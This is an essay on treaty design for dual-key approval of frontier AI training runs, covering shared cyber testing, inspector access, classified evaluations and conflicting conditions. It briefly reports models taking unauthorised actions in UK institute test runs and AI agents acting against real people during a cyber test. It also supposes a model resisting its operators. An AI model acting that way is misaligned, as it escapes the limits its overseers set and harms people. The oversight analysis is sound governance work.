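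American law can divide authority over nuclear power by purpose because only one government is in charge of safety. But under dual-key approval, both approvers would want to prevent a cyberattack, so purpose wouldn't distinguish their reviews.

Purpose is still useful for the narrower task of detecting hidden aims. Vermont's legislators used economics to hide a concern about safety, whereas members of a treaty body would be tempted to use safety to hide an economic aim. The Second Circuit's first step, checking whether the measure would achieve its stated aim, guards against both kinds of concealment. Paragraph 4 of the sample clause already includes this check because it requires every condition to reduce the danger that justified it. A tribunal could apply that rule without finding out why anyone voted as they did.

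### One risk assessment for the whole EU

The EU approves genetically modified crops once for all its members, after the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks. For years some governments disputed those assessments and banned approved crops anyway. Directive 2015/412 gave them two lawful ways to stop a crop from being grown on their territory.

The first is to ask, during the EU approval, for the company to leave the state's territory out. The state doesn't have to give a reason, and if the company doesn't object within 30 days, the approval excludes that territory. The second is for the state to pass its own ban on "compelling grounds such as" these:

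- environmental policy objectives
- town and country planning
- land use
- socio-economic impacts
- keeping genetically modified material out of other products
- agricultural policy objectives
- public policy, though not as the only ground.

A ban must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and its grounds may "in no case" conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. A government could argue that modified maize doesn't suit a region of small organic farms, but not that it kills butterflies if the EU assessment had found that risk negligible. The words "such as" leave the list of grounds open, but any ground a government adds must not conflict with the risk assessment either.

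Seventeen countries and four regions (Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) opted out in 2015. All of them used a temporary version of the first route, which covered crops that the EU had already approved or was considering. The companies didn't object, so no government had to rely on the listed grounds. The opt-outs show that governments wanted a way to refuse, but they give almost no evidence of whether the grounds work. The EU's Court of Justice later upheld the procedure in a case about an Italian farmer who had planted the maize despite the ban.

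An earlier case shows how firmly a scientific finding can bind a state. In 2013 Italy banned MON 810, a modified maize, as an emergency measure, although the European Food Safety Authority found nothing new in Italy's evidence. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a state could take such a measure only if the crop was evidently likely to pose a serious risk, and that general precaution wasn't enough. By then, however, Italy had used the 2015 opt-out to exclude the same maize, so its farmers still couldn't plant it despite the ruling.

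That result would be acceptable for a home state, which should be free to refuse a training run for its own reasons. It would be worse if the home state's finding bound the international body, because a government that wanted the model could declare it harmless. If the international body's finding bound the home state, the state might have to ignore its own intelligence about a planned attack. A binding finding is therefore safer if it comes from someone other than the two approvers.

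It also needs an exception for new evidence. In a 2024 pesticide case, the Court of Justice held that a state may depart from another state's risk assessment if more reliable scientific data, which the other state did not take into account, show an unacceptable risk.

### One cyber test with two questions

Suppose an independent laboratory tests a partly trained model on 200 simulated break-ins. Half the targets are power-grid controls that utilities use worldwide, and the other half are water-plant controls that hardly anyone uses outside the home state. The model takes over 12 of the 100 grid systems and 48 of the 100 water systems, an overall success rate of 30 percent.

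The international body assesses whether the finished model would reach the danger line for attacks abroad. Suppose that line is a 30 percent success rate on the grid systems, and forecasters expect the finished model to score 18 percent, with a standard deviation of six points. The forecast is two standard deviations below the line, so the model has about a 2 percent chance of reaching it. That is far below the one-in-ten threshold, so the body must approve the run unless another listed harm applies.

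The home state asks whether the model would endanger the country's own water supply. A success rate of 48 percent before training has finished is a good reason to worry. The state could refuse the run, or make the developer wait until the water plants have replaced their controls. Both approvers can accept the test result and still reach different decisions, because they are protecting different people.

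The laboratory has to report the two scores separately. If it reported only the overall 30 percent, the international body might refuse the run because of a danger to the home state's water, which is outside that body's remit, and the home state would underestimate the risk to its plants.

The approvers could still argue about the grid score. Twelve successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 20 percent, and a nervous delegate would cite the upper figure. The laboratory could settle much of this disagreement by running more attempts. If each approver ran its own test instead, they would have to argue about the tests as well as the model.

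The sample clause could handle shared evidence like this:

> 12. If both approvers need the same test, a laboratory that both have accepted shall run it and report separately on each approver's question.
> 13. Both approvers are bound by the laboratory's findings about what the model did. Each approver shall decide for itself whether those findings justify a refusal or a condition under its own list.
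> 14. An approver may depart from a finding only if it has reliable evidence that the laboratory did not consider. It shall first give that evidence to the laboratory, which shall report again within ten days.
> 15. Despite paragraph 4, the Body may also refuse a run if the developer does not meet the level of protection against theft of model weights set in Annex C. An examiner whom both approvers have accepted shall report only whether the developer meets that level.

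Approvers who share evidence under paragraph 13 also share its mistakes. A second laboratory could repeat a random sample of the tests to catch careless work, but this might not reveal a flaw in a test's design, which is one reason for paragraph 14. If the home state has intelligence that it can't give to the laboratory, it could still refuse approval on another published ground and show the intelligence to the judge described in paragraph 11.

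Paragraph 15 contains the special rule that weight security needs. Annex C could use a scale like the one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. The scale's five levels range from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The treaty could require a higher level for more dangerous models.

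The two approvers might struggle to agree on an examiner, and the examiner would be an obvious target for spies. How much access any foreign inspector should have is a separate problem.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

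Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and software updates, and most countries rely on the same few methods. A serious weakness in one of those methods would be a national security matter for the United States and a danger to everyone else.

The companies answered on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), in which they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

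*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argued against slowing the research. She favoured careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume that discoveries would stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, a pause would delay the people who repair encryption without reliably stopping those who want to break it.

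History gives some support to both sides. In the 1970s, IBM's researchers knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics published the method around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM described the earlier secrecy in 1994. The secret got out, as Goldwasser would expect, but defenders had more than 15 years before it did. It lasted that long because so few people could do the work. Any company with a strong enough model can now search for weaknesses, so the next secret may not last as long.

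None of the four methods handles this case well. Dividing by question has the international body assess the danger to foreign essential services and the home state decide who may see American secrets, but both would find their answers in the same technical paper. Dividing by purpose is difficult because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. There is no public evidence that the agency wanted to exploit these particular weaknesses, but a foreign government couldn't rule it out.

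Dividing the criteria by stage fails because the discovery came from research, not from an application to train or release a model. A laboratory would have to study the weakness before anyone could make a binding finding, and that would teach more people how to use it.

A treaty could require the home state to tell a few vetted cryptographers from several countries that a weakness exists and how serious it is, but let it withhold the technique at first. The international body needs at least this information to judge the developer's next run, because a model that finds such weaknesses might reach the danger line for cyberattacks.

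Even a warning without details reveals information, because an attacker who learns that a weakness exists knows it is worth searching for. In 2015 the NSA advised users to prepare for quantum-resistant encryption but didn't fully explain the timing, and cryptographers speculated about what it had discovered.

The treaty would also need to settle when to disclose the weakness fully. Software companies often get 90 days to repair an ordinary flaw before the finder publishes it, but replacing an encryption method takes far longer. The United States published its first main standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024 and aims to complete most of the change by 2035. A fixed deadline could expose everyone who hadn't yet switched, but without a deadline the home state could keep the weakness for its spies. The vetted cryptographers could review the secrecy every six months and recommend when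 to tell the companies and governments that need to act. Some of them would probably have links to their own countries' intelligence services, so the arrangement would still depend on trust.

The sample clause requires reasons for a refusal, restriction or condition, but not for a request, which is what the NSA reportedly made. A company that depends on government goodwill may find a request hard to decline, so paragraph 9 should also cover any official request to stop research or withhold evidence from the international body.

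### When the test itself is secret

Some of the criteria for judging a model's nuclear risks are themselves classified, whereas cryptographers could at least describe how serious a weakness is without revealing the technique. Under US law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it. As with biological weapons, a good test contains some of the dangerous knowledge, and the marking scheme alone could guide a weapons programme. Anthropic has had the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluate its models for nuclear risks, but wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results.

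Showing such criteria to an international body could also break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from helping other states make nuclear weapons. Most members of an AI body would be among those other states.

Arms control experts solved part of this problem in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to check whether a sealed container held plutonium from weapons. It measured secret properties of the contents but showed inspectors only a red or green light. Those inspectors could know what the equipment checked for, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Inspectors relying on a classified AI test would see whether a model passed without knowing what the test checked for.

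A second nuclear power could check the home state's result. Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons information under an agreement since 1958, so a British laboratory might be able to review an American test. That review would do little to reassure China.

The sample clause leaves nuclear weapons off the international list, although California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both include them. Leaving them off is easier to defend than leaving off biological weapons, because a bomb-maker needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium as well as knowledge, and governments already guard and track those materials. If drafters want to include nuclear weapons, they should tell the other members that most of them will have to accept a result they can't check.

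## Settle contradictory decisions and conditions

Two approvers can accept the same test result and still give a developer answers that seem contradictory, though sometimes the developer can comply with both. If the international body approves a training run and the home state refuses it because the local grid can't power the data centre, the developer can comply with both decisions by not training, since the approval allows the run but doesn't require it.

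A drafter needs to distinguish four situations:

- One approver refuses on a ground from its own list.
- One approver refuses on a ground that belongs only to the other.
- Both approve, but on conditions that the developer can't meet together.
- One approver's rules prevent the other from reviewing the run.

A treaty could let the stricter condition prevail, or let the international body's condition prevail when that condition addresses a harm on the international list. It could also require the approvers to consult each other for a fixed number of days, or send the dispute to a tribunal. None of these rules suits all four situations.

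### A refusal on a permitted ground

In the grid case, the home state's refusal stops the run, so there is no conflict to resolve. A treaty rule that "the international decision prevails" could do harm here, because the body's approval might override that refusal and force a data centre onto a grid that can't supply it. Any rule of precedence should therefore apply only to conditions. A tribunal may check that a refusal followed the treaty, but it shouldn't judge which approver made the better decision.

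An applicant can respond to a refusal by changing the project and applying again. In April 2023 Britain's competition authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard because of its likely effect on cloud gaming. The European Commission approved the same deal in May, on conditions. Nobody had to reconcile the two decisions, because Microsoft agreed to sell cloud rights to Ubisoft and Britain cleared the revised deal in October. An AI developer could similarly move a training run to another site or make it smaller.

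### A refusal on the other approver's ground

Suppose the international body refuses a run because the data centre would take too much water from a nearby river. Paragraph 4 of the sample clause bars that ground, so the body has exceeded its powers. A rule that the stricter decision prevails would still give the refusal effect. Consultation could let the body trade an objection it had no right to make for some other concession. A rule that the body prevails within its list doesn't help until someone decides whether the ground is on the list, which a tribunal should do.

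An early dispute at the UN's shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization, shows how a body can add a criterion without admitting it. In 1959 its assembly had to elect a safety committee that included at least eight of "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia and Panama ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, but the assembly passed them over, and several governments argued that foreigners really owned the ships. The International Court of Justice advised in June 1960 that registered tonnage was the test, so the assembly had not followed its own treaty. The assembly replaced the committee the following year.

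That opinion came 17 months after the vote. An AI tribunal should rule within about ten days, and the run should wait until then, because a developer can still start a delayed run later but nobody can reliably undo a dangerous one. The tribunal should be able to cancel the refusal and order a new decision, but not to approve the run itself, because it has no scientists to judge the danger. If the body cited both the river and a biological forecast, the tribunal should uphold the refusal only if the forecast alone would justify it.

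The home state is less likely to exceed its powers, because it writes its own schedule of grounds. But it would exceed them if it declared a model harmless and told the developer to ignore the international body's refusal.

### Conditions that a developer can't meet together

If one approver requires a developer to keep its training records for two years and the other requires five, the developer can satisfy both by keeping them for five. The stricter condition should apply when two conditions differ only in degree.

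The rule fails when a developer cannot meet one condition without breaking the other. Suppose the body tells a developer to keep every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) for two years, so that scientists can investigate if the finished model starts resisting its operators. Suppose the home state also tells the developer to delete each checkpoint after 30 days, because spies could steal it. Neither condition is stricter than the other, because they address different dangers.

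US hydropower law settles some conflicts according to which agency is responsible for the subject. When a dam would stand on certain federal reservations, such as national forests, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must include in its licence whatever conditions the department that manages the land considers necessary to protect it. Since 2005, the parties have been able to demand a hearing of no more than 90 days on disputed facts. An AI treaty could likewise say that the international condition prevails on subjects in the international body's list, in which case the developer would keep its checkpoints.

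However, this would settle less than it seems to, because the home state could then refuse the run. In a dual-key regime, attaching a condition amounts to refusing the run unless the developer meets it. A rule of precedence cannot make a government approve a run without a safeguard it considers essential.

Compulsory consultation suits this situation better. The approvers might agree within the ten days allowed that the developer will keep only three checkpoints, encrypt them and split the key so that no single person can open them. If they can't agree, each must change its condition, drop it or refuse the run on a ground from its own list. A tribunal would be useful for narrower questions, such as whether the two conditions conflict.

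Delay costs more once training has begun. Suppose the home state introduces its deletion rule in the sixth week of a run on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Stopping for ten days of talks would waste up to $48 million (100,000 × 24 × $2 × 10), though the developer might find other work for some of the chips. The developer should be able to continue under whichever condition is easier to reverse. It could store the checkpoints offline for the ten days and delete them later, but it couldn't restore them once deleted.

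### Why the treaty may not bind the developer

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. A narrow exception applies if the state's consent to the treaty plainly violated a fundamental rule of that law about who could give it. A home state whose export law blocks an international review therefore remains responsible to the other members, even if that law left its officials no choice.

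The developer isn't a party to the treaty, though, and courts in its country may apply national law instead. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them promptly of their right to contact their consulate. José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the ruling created an international obligation but held that it wasn't enforceable in American courts unless Congress passed a law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

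Decisions that a treaty body makes after ratification are weaker still. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, decide how much of certain chemicals each country may use. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the EPA had allowed more of the pesticide methyl bromide than those decisions permitted. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the decisions were political commitments and that American courts couldn't enforce them as law. An AI body's refusal to approve a training run might have the same status.

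Countries differ in how they give treaties legal force. The Dutch constitution puts some treaty provisions above national statutes, while British courts generally can't enforce a treaty until Parliament has put it into domestic law. A treaty that relied on each country's usual practice would bind some developers and not others.

The drafter can require each home state to pass a law that makes both approvals compulsory and lets its courts enforce the tribunal's rulings. Until a state passes this law, its developers shouldn't be able to apply for international approval. This requirement could delay the treaty for years, and the national law might contain exceptions that the treaty doesn't allow. For example, the US statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the Convention gives its members no such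 right. Congress could also later pass a statute that contradicted the AI treaty, and American courts would normally follow the statute.

### When the home state's rules shut out the international body

The most damaging contradiction arises before the international body makes any decision. If the home state bars foreigners from using an unreleased model or classifies the model's test results, the body has no evidence to judge, and the developer can't supply it without breaking the law.

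If the stricter rule prevailed, any home state could make the international review unworkable by passing a secrecy law. If the international body took precedence, the developer's staff would still obey their own government, because wilfully violating US export controls carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. Consultation helps if the home state wants a solution, but a government that doesn't can prolong the talks until training ends. A tribunal can rule that the state has broken the treaty, but it can't give the body access to the data centre.

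The treaty therefore needs a default that works even when reviewers are denied access. The simplest is to withhold approval until the body has the required evidence. Its 60-day deadline wouldn't run while the home state withheld that evidence, and the developer would have to wait. A home state that wanted its company to finish the run would then have a reason to find a way to give reviewers access.

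The body could exploit this default by asking for evidence that no government would give. It should be allowed to demand only what Annex B lists, and the home state should be allowed to offer another method of answering the same question.

### The dispute over testing Claude Mythos 5.1

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, but it depends on developers to volunteer them. In April 2026 it tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time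 Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests.

Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration, but nobody has confirmed that the administration asked Anthropic to withhold this model.

There are other possible explanations. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes access to version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 despite similar limits. Those tests may have been the problem. The institute's researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests afterwards, so it might have wanted better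 containment before sharing a stronger model.

There is much stronger evidence of government pressure over later models. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

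A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That would include Mythos 5.1, though this is an inference. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release around the same time, so either the policy had exceptions or American testers had already finished testing that model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

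Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House's stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A treaty could accommodate that aim by giving the home state a head start of a few days, but an open-ended wait would defeat the review. Ticong notes that testers who arrive after release miss the period when the developer can still change its safeguards before launch. If the review covers a training run, a late reviewer would test a checkpoint that the developer had already trained past.

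The White House made a request, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptography research, and it may have similar influence over other access decisions. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's report that the companies' lists of trusted partners now need government approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary. The rule on blocked evidence therefore has to cover requests as well as laws.

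Britain had no enforceable right to the model. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. The recommendation is meant to keep services available for Britain's defence, but the same argument applies to testing, because a company can't promise access that its government may forbid.

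### What the United States lets nuclear inspectors see

The United States has already agreed to let foreign inspectors into sensitive places, with large exceptions, under an Additional Protocol to its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Additional Protocols give the IAEA more information and let inspectors visit places beyond those where a state has declared nuclear material. The American protocol came into force in January 2009, more than ten years after the government signed it. Congress had to pass an implementing law first.

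Article 1 of the American protocol contains a national security exclusion, which lets the United States not apply the protocol where it would give the Agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related places and information. The US government regards the decision to use the exclusion as its own, so the inspectors can't appeal it.

The protocol also provides for managed access, under which inspectors enter but the host controls what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists typical methods, such as covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a sample of rooms instead of searching them all. Under Article 7 of the protocol, managed access can protect commercial secrets as well as information that would help someone build a weapon. It must not stop the Agency from doing what is necessary to provide credible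 assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear activity at the location.

An AI treaty should copy managed access but not the national security exclusion. The exclusion does little damage in the nuclear case because everyone knows the United States has nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it to have them, so inspectors don't go there to find out whether it does. Countries without nuclear weapons get managed access under the standard protocol without the exclusion, because inspectors are looking for secret weapons activity there. In AI, the states with the strongest developers most need inspection, and any of them could exclude a frontier model by describing it as having direct national security significance.

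If the United States or China insisted on an exclusion, the treaty could let that state keep inspectors away from a run, but the body would not approve the run. Other members would at least be able to see the exclusion.

The protocol's time limits are also useful. The Agency normally has to give 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site for other work. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes challenge inspections for chemical weapons that can start within 12 hours of notification. This speed depends on earlier preparation. Under the protocol, a state has three months to reject a proposed inspector and one month to issue a visa to an accepted one, so disputes over inspectors take place before anyone needs to visit.

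### An example from May 2028

Suppose a dual-key treaty is in force and a developer starts a training run on 1 March 2028, expecting to finish on 30 June. Annex B requires the body's inspectors, all of them foreign, to test a checkpoint that the developer will save on 1 May. The test takes ten days. The developer may continue training until 15 May but must then wait for the result. On 20 April the home state announces that its law forbids foreigners from using an unreleased frontier model without a licence.

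The simplest response is to apply for a licence that day. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models gives a rough guide to the wait. The Commerce Department approved limited use of Mythos 5 two weeks after the order, following what Fortune (2026) calls intensive talks. If the licence also took two weeks, the inspectors could start on 4 May and finish on 14 May, one day before the developer has to stop. If it took 60 days, they would finish on 29 June, and the chips would have been idle for 45 days. At the earlier price of $4.8 million a day, that would cost up to $216 million.

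The treaty could avoid this by arranging access in advance, in one of four ways.

| Route | Result if arranged in advance | Result if officials start on 20 April | Main cost in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing licence for inspectors | 11 May | 14 May at the June 2026 pace | The home state has to admit people whose governments it may distrust |
| Cleared inspectors | 11 May | Late October, if vetting takes six months | The home state chooses who inspects its developer |
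| On-site testing | 14 May, with three days to set up | 17 May, because the inspectors still need a licence | The inspectors depend on the developer's equipment |
| Home-state testing to the body's protocol | 11 May | 11 May, if testers are available | Other members have to believe the home state |

When it joined the treaty, the home state would issue a standing licence covering a pool of inspectors for every test in Annex B, so individual runs would not need their own. The June approval is a partial precedent. The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* reports that it cleared foreign members of approved organisations, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. The government was willing to license people through their organisation and not just by nationality. But those were American organisations protecting American infrastructure, and a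 treaty body with Chinese staff would be much harder to accept. The home state would want the power to revoke the licence, so the treaty should let it remove a named inspector for cause but not suspend the whole pool during a test.

Clearing the inspectors would reassure the home state more, because its own officials would vet them, but it would be too slow in an emergency. In the example, six months of vetting from 20 April would end long after the training run. The United States also normally clears only its own citizens, although officials can give foreigners limited access. More seriously, the home state could reject everyone from a rival country, which would then have little reason to trust the reports. A workable compromise would give the state the protocol's three months to object to individuals, but require it to accept at least one inspector from each large group of members.

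On-site testing would keep the weights in the developer's data centre. The inspectors would use a supervised terminal to send tasks to the model and record its answers, without seeing its code or training method. This would protect most of the developer's secrets, but the inspectors would still need a licence, as foreigners inside the United States did under the June order.

The inspectors would also have to know that they were testing the right checkpoint. When the developer saved the checkpoint on 1 May, it could give the body a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. If someone later substituted a weaker model, the fingerprint wouldn't match. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the developer had saved the wrong model in the first place, so the inspectors would need some training records too. They would also have to keep the test tasks secret, because a developer that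 saw them could train its next model to pass them.

A foreign laboratory wouldn't necessarily be safer than the developer's premises. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents took action against real people during one of its cyber tests. The institute tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests before resuming most of the work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If every review depended on one laboratory, a similar pause could delay every developer's run for weeks.

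Home-state testing would be the quickest to arrange. Government testers would follow the body's instructions and send it the results, and no foreigner would have access to the model. But other members would have to trust a government whose motives they may doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The report doesn't show that anyone changed a result, but a foreign government would have reason to worry that someone could.

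The international body could employ the home state's citizens to watch the tests. They wouldn't be foreigners under that state's export law, though they would still need permission to pass controlled technology to the body. Permission would be easier to get for a score and a short account of how the testers obtained it than for the model's answers. Rival governments would probably still want their own inspector present.

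The best arrangement combines a standing licence with on-site testing. If the inspectors were briefly delayed, for instance by late visas, the developer could train for another two weeks on the basis of the home state's test, but could not finish the run until the inspectors had done their own. The home state could also test the checkpoint alone for four days before the inspectors began on 5 May. The inspectors could still finish on 15 May if they had already set up their equipment.

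### A clause for contradictions

The sample clause could deal with these situations in five paragraphs:

> 16. If a developer cannot meet both approvers' conditions, the approvers shall consult for up to ten days. Each shall then change its condition, withdraw it, or refuse the run under its own list. Until they do, a developer whose run has already begun shall follow the condition whose effects are easier to reverse.
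> 17. A tribunal shall decide within ten days of a complaint whether an approver has exceeded its powers. It may cancel a decision and order a new one, but may not approve a run.
> 18. A developer may apply to the Body only after its home state has made this treaty enforceable in its courts and licensed the Body's inspectors to carry out the tests in Annex B.
> 19. The home state may control what inspectors see, as long as they can still answer the Body's questions. It may test each checkpoint for up to four days before the inspectors test it.
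> 20. If the home state's law, or a request from its officials, keeps evidence listed in Annex B from the Body, the deadline in paragraph 5 does not run. The developer may not train past the point at which Annex B requires the Body's answer.

Paragraph 18 moves most of the legal argument to the time when a state joins, so a government that can't get the necessary law through its legislature will find out before its developer has filled a data centre with chips.

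Paragraph 20 works only if the home state enforces it. A government that wanted a model badly enough could shut out the inspectors and let its developer continue training. The body could then do little more than report the breach. As Wasil explains, the IAEA can't intervene directly either and relies on the UN Security Council and individual governments to act on its findings. Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures after Syria violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China both have Security Council vetoes, so a treaty that left enforcement to the Council would be weakest against the two states with the strongest developers.

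Other governments could respond by refusing to buy the finished model or by building their own. The University of Surrey cites satellite navigation as a warning, because the possibility that the United States might deny others its GPS signal was enough to make Europe fund a rival system, Galileo. A home state that shut out inspectors without explanation might face more foreign competitors, some with weaker safety rules.
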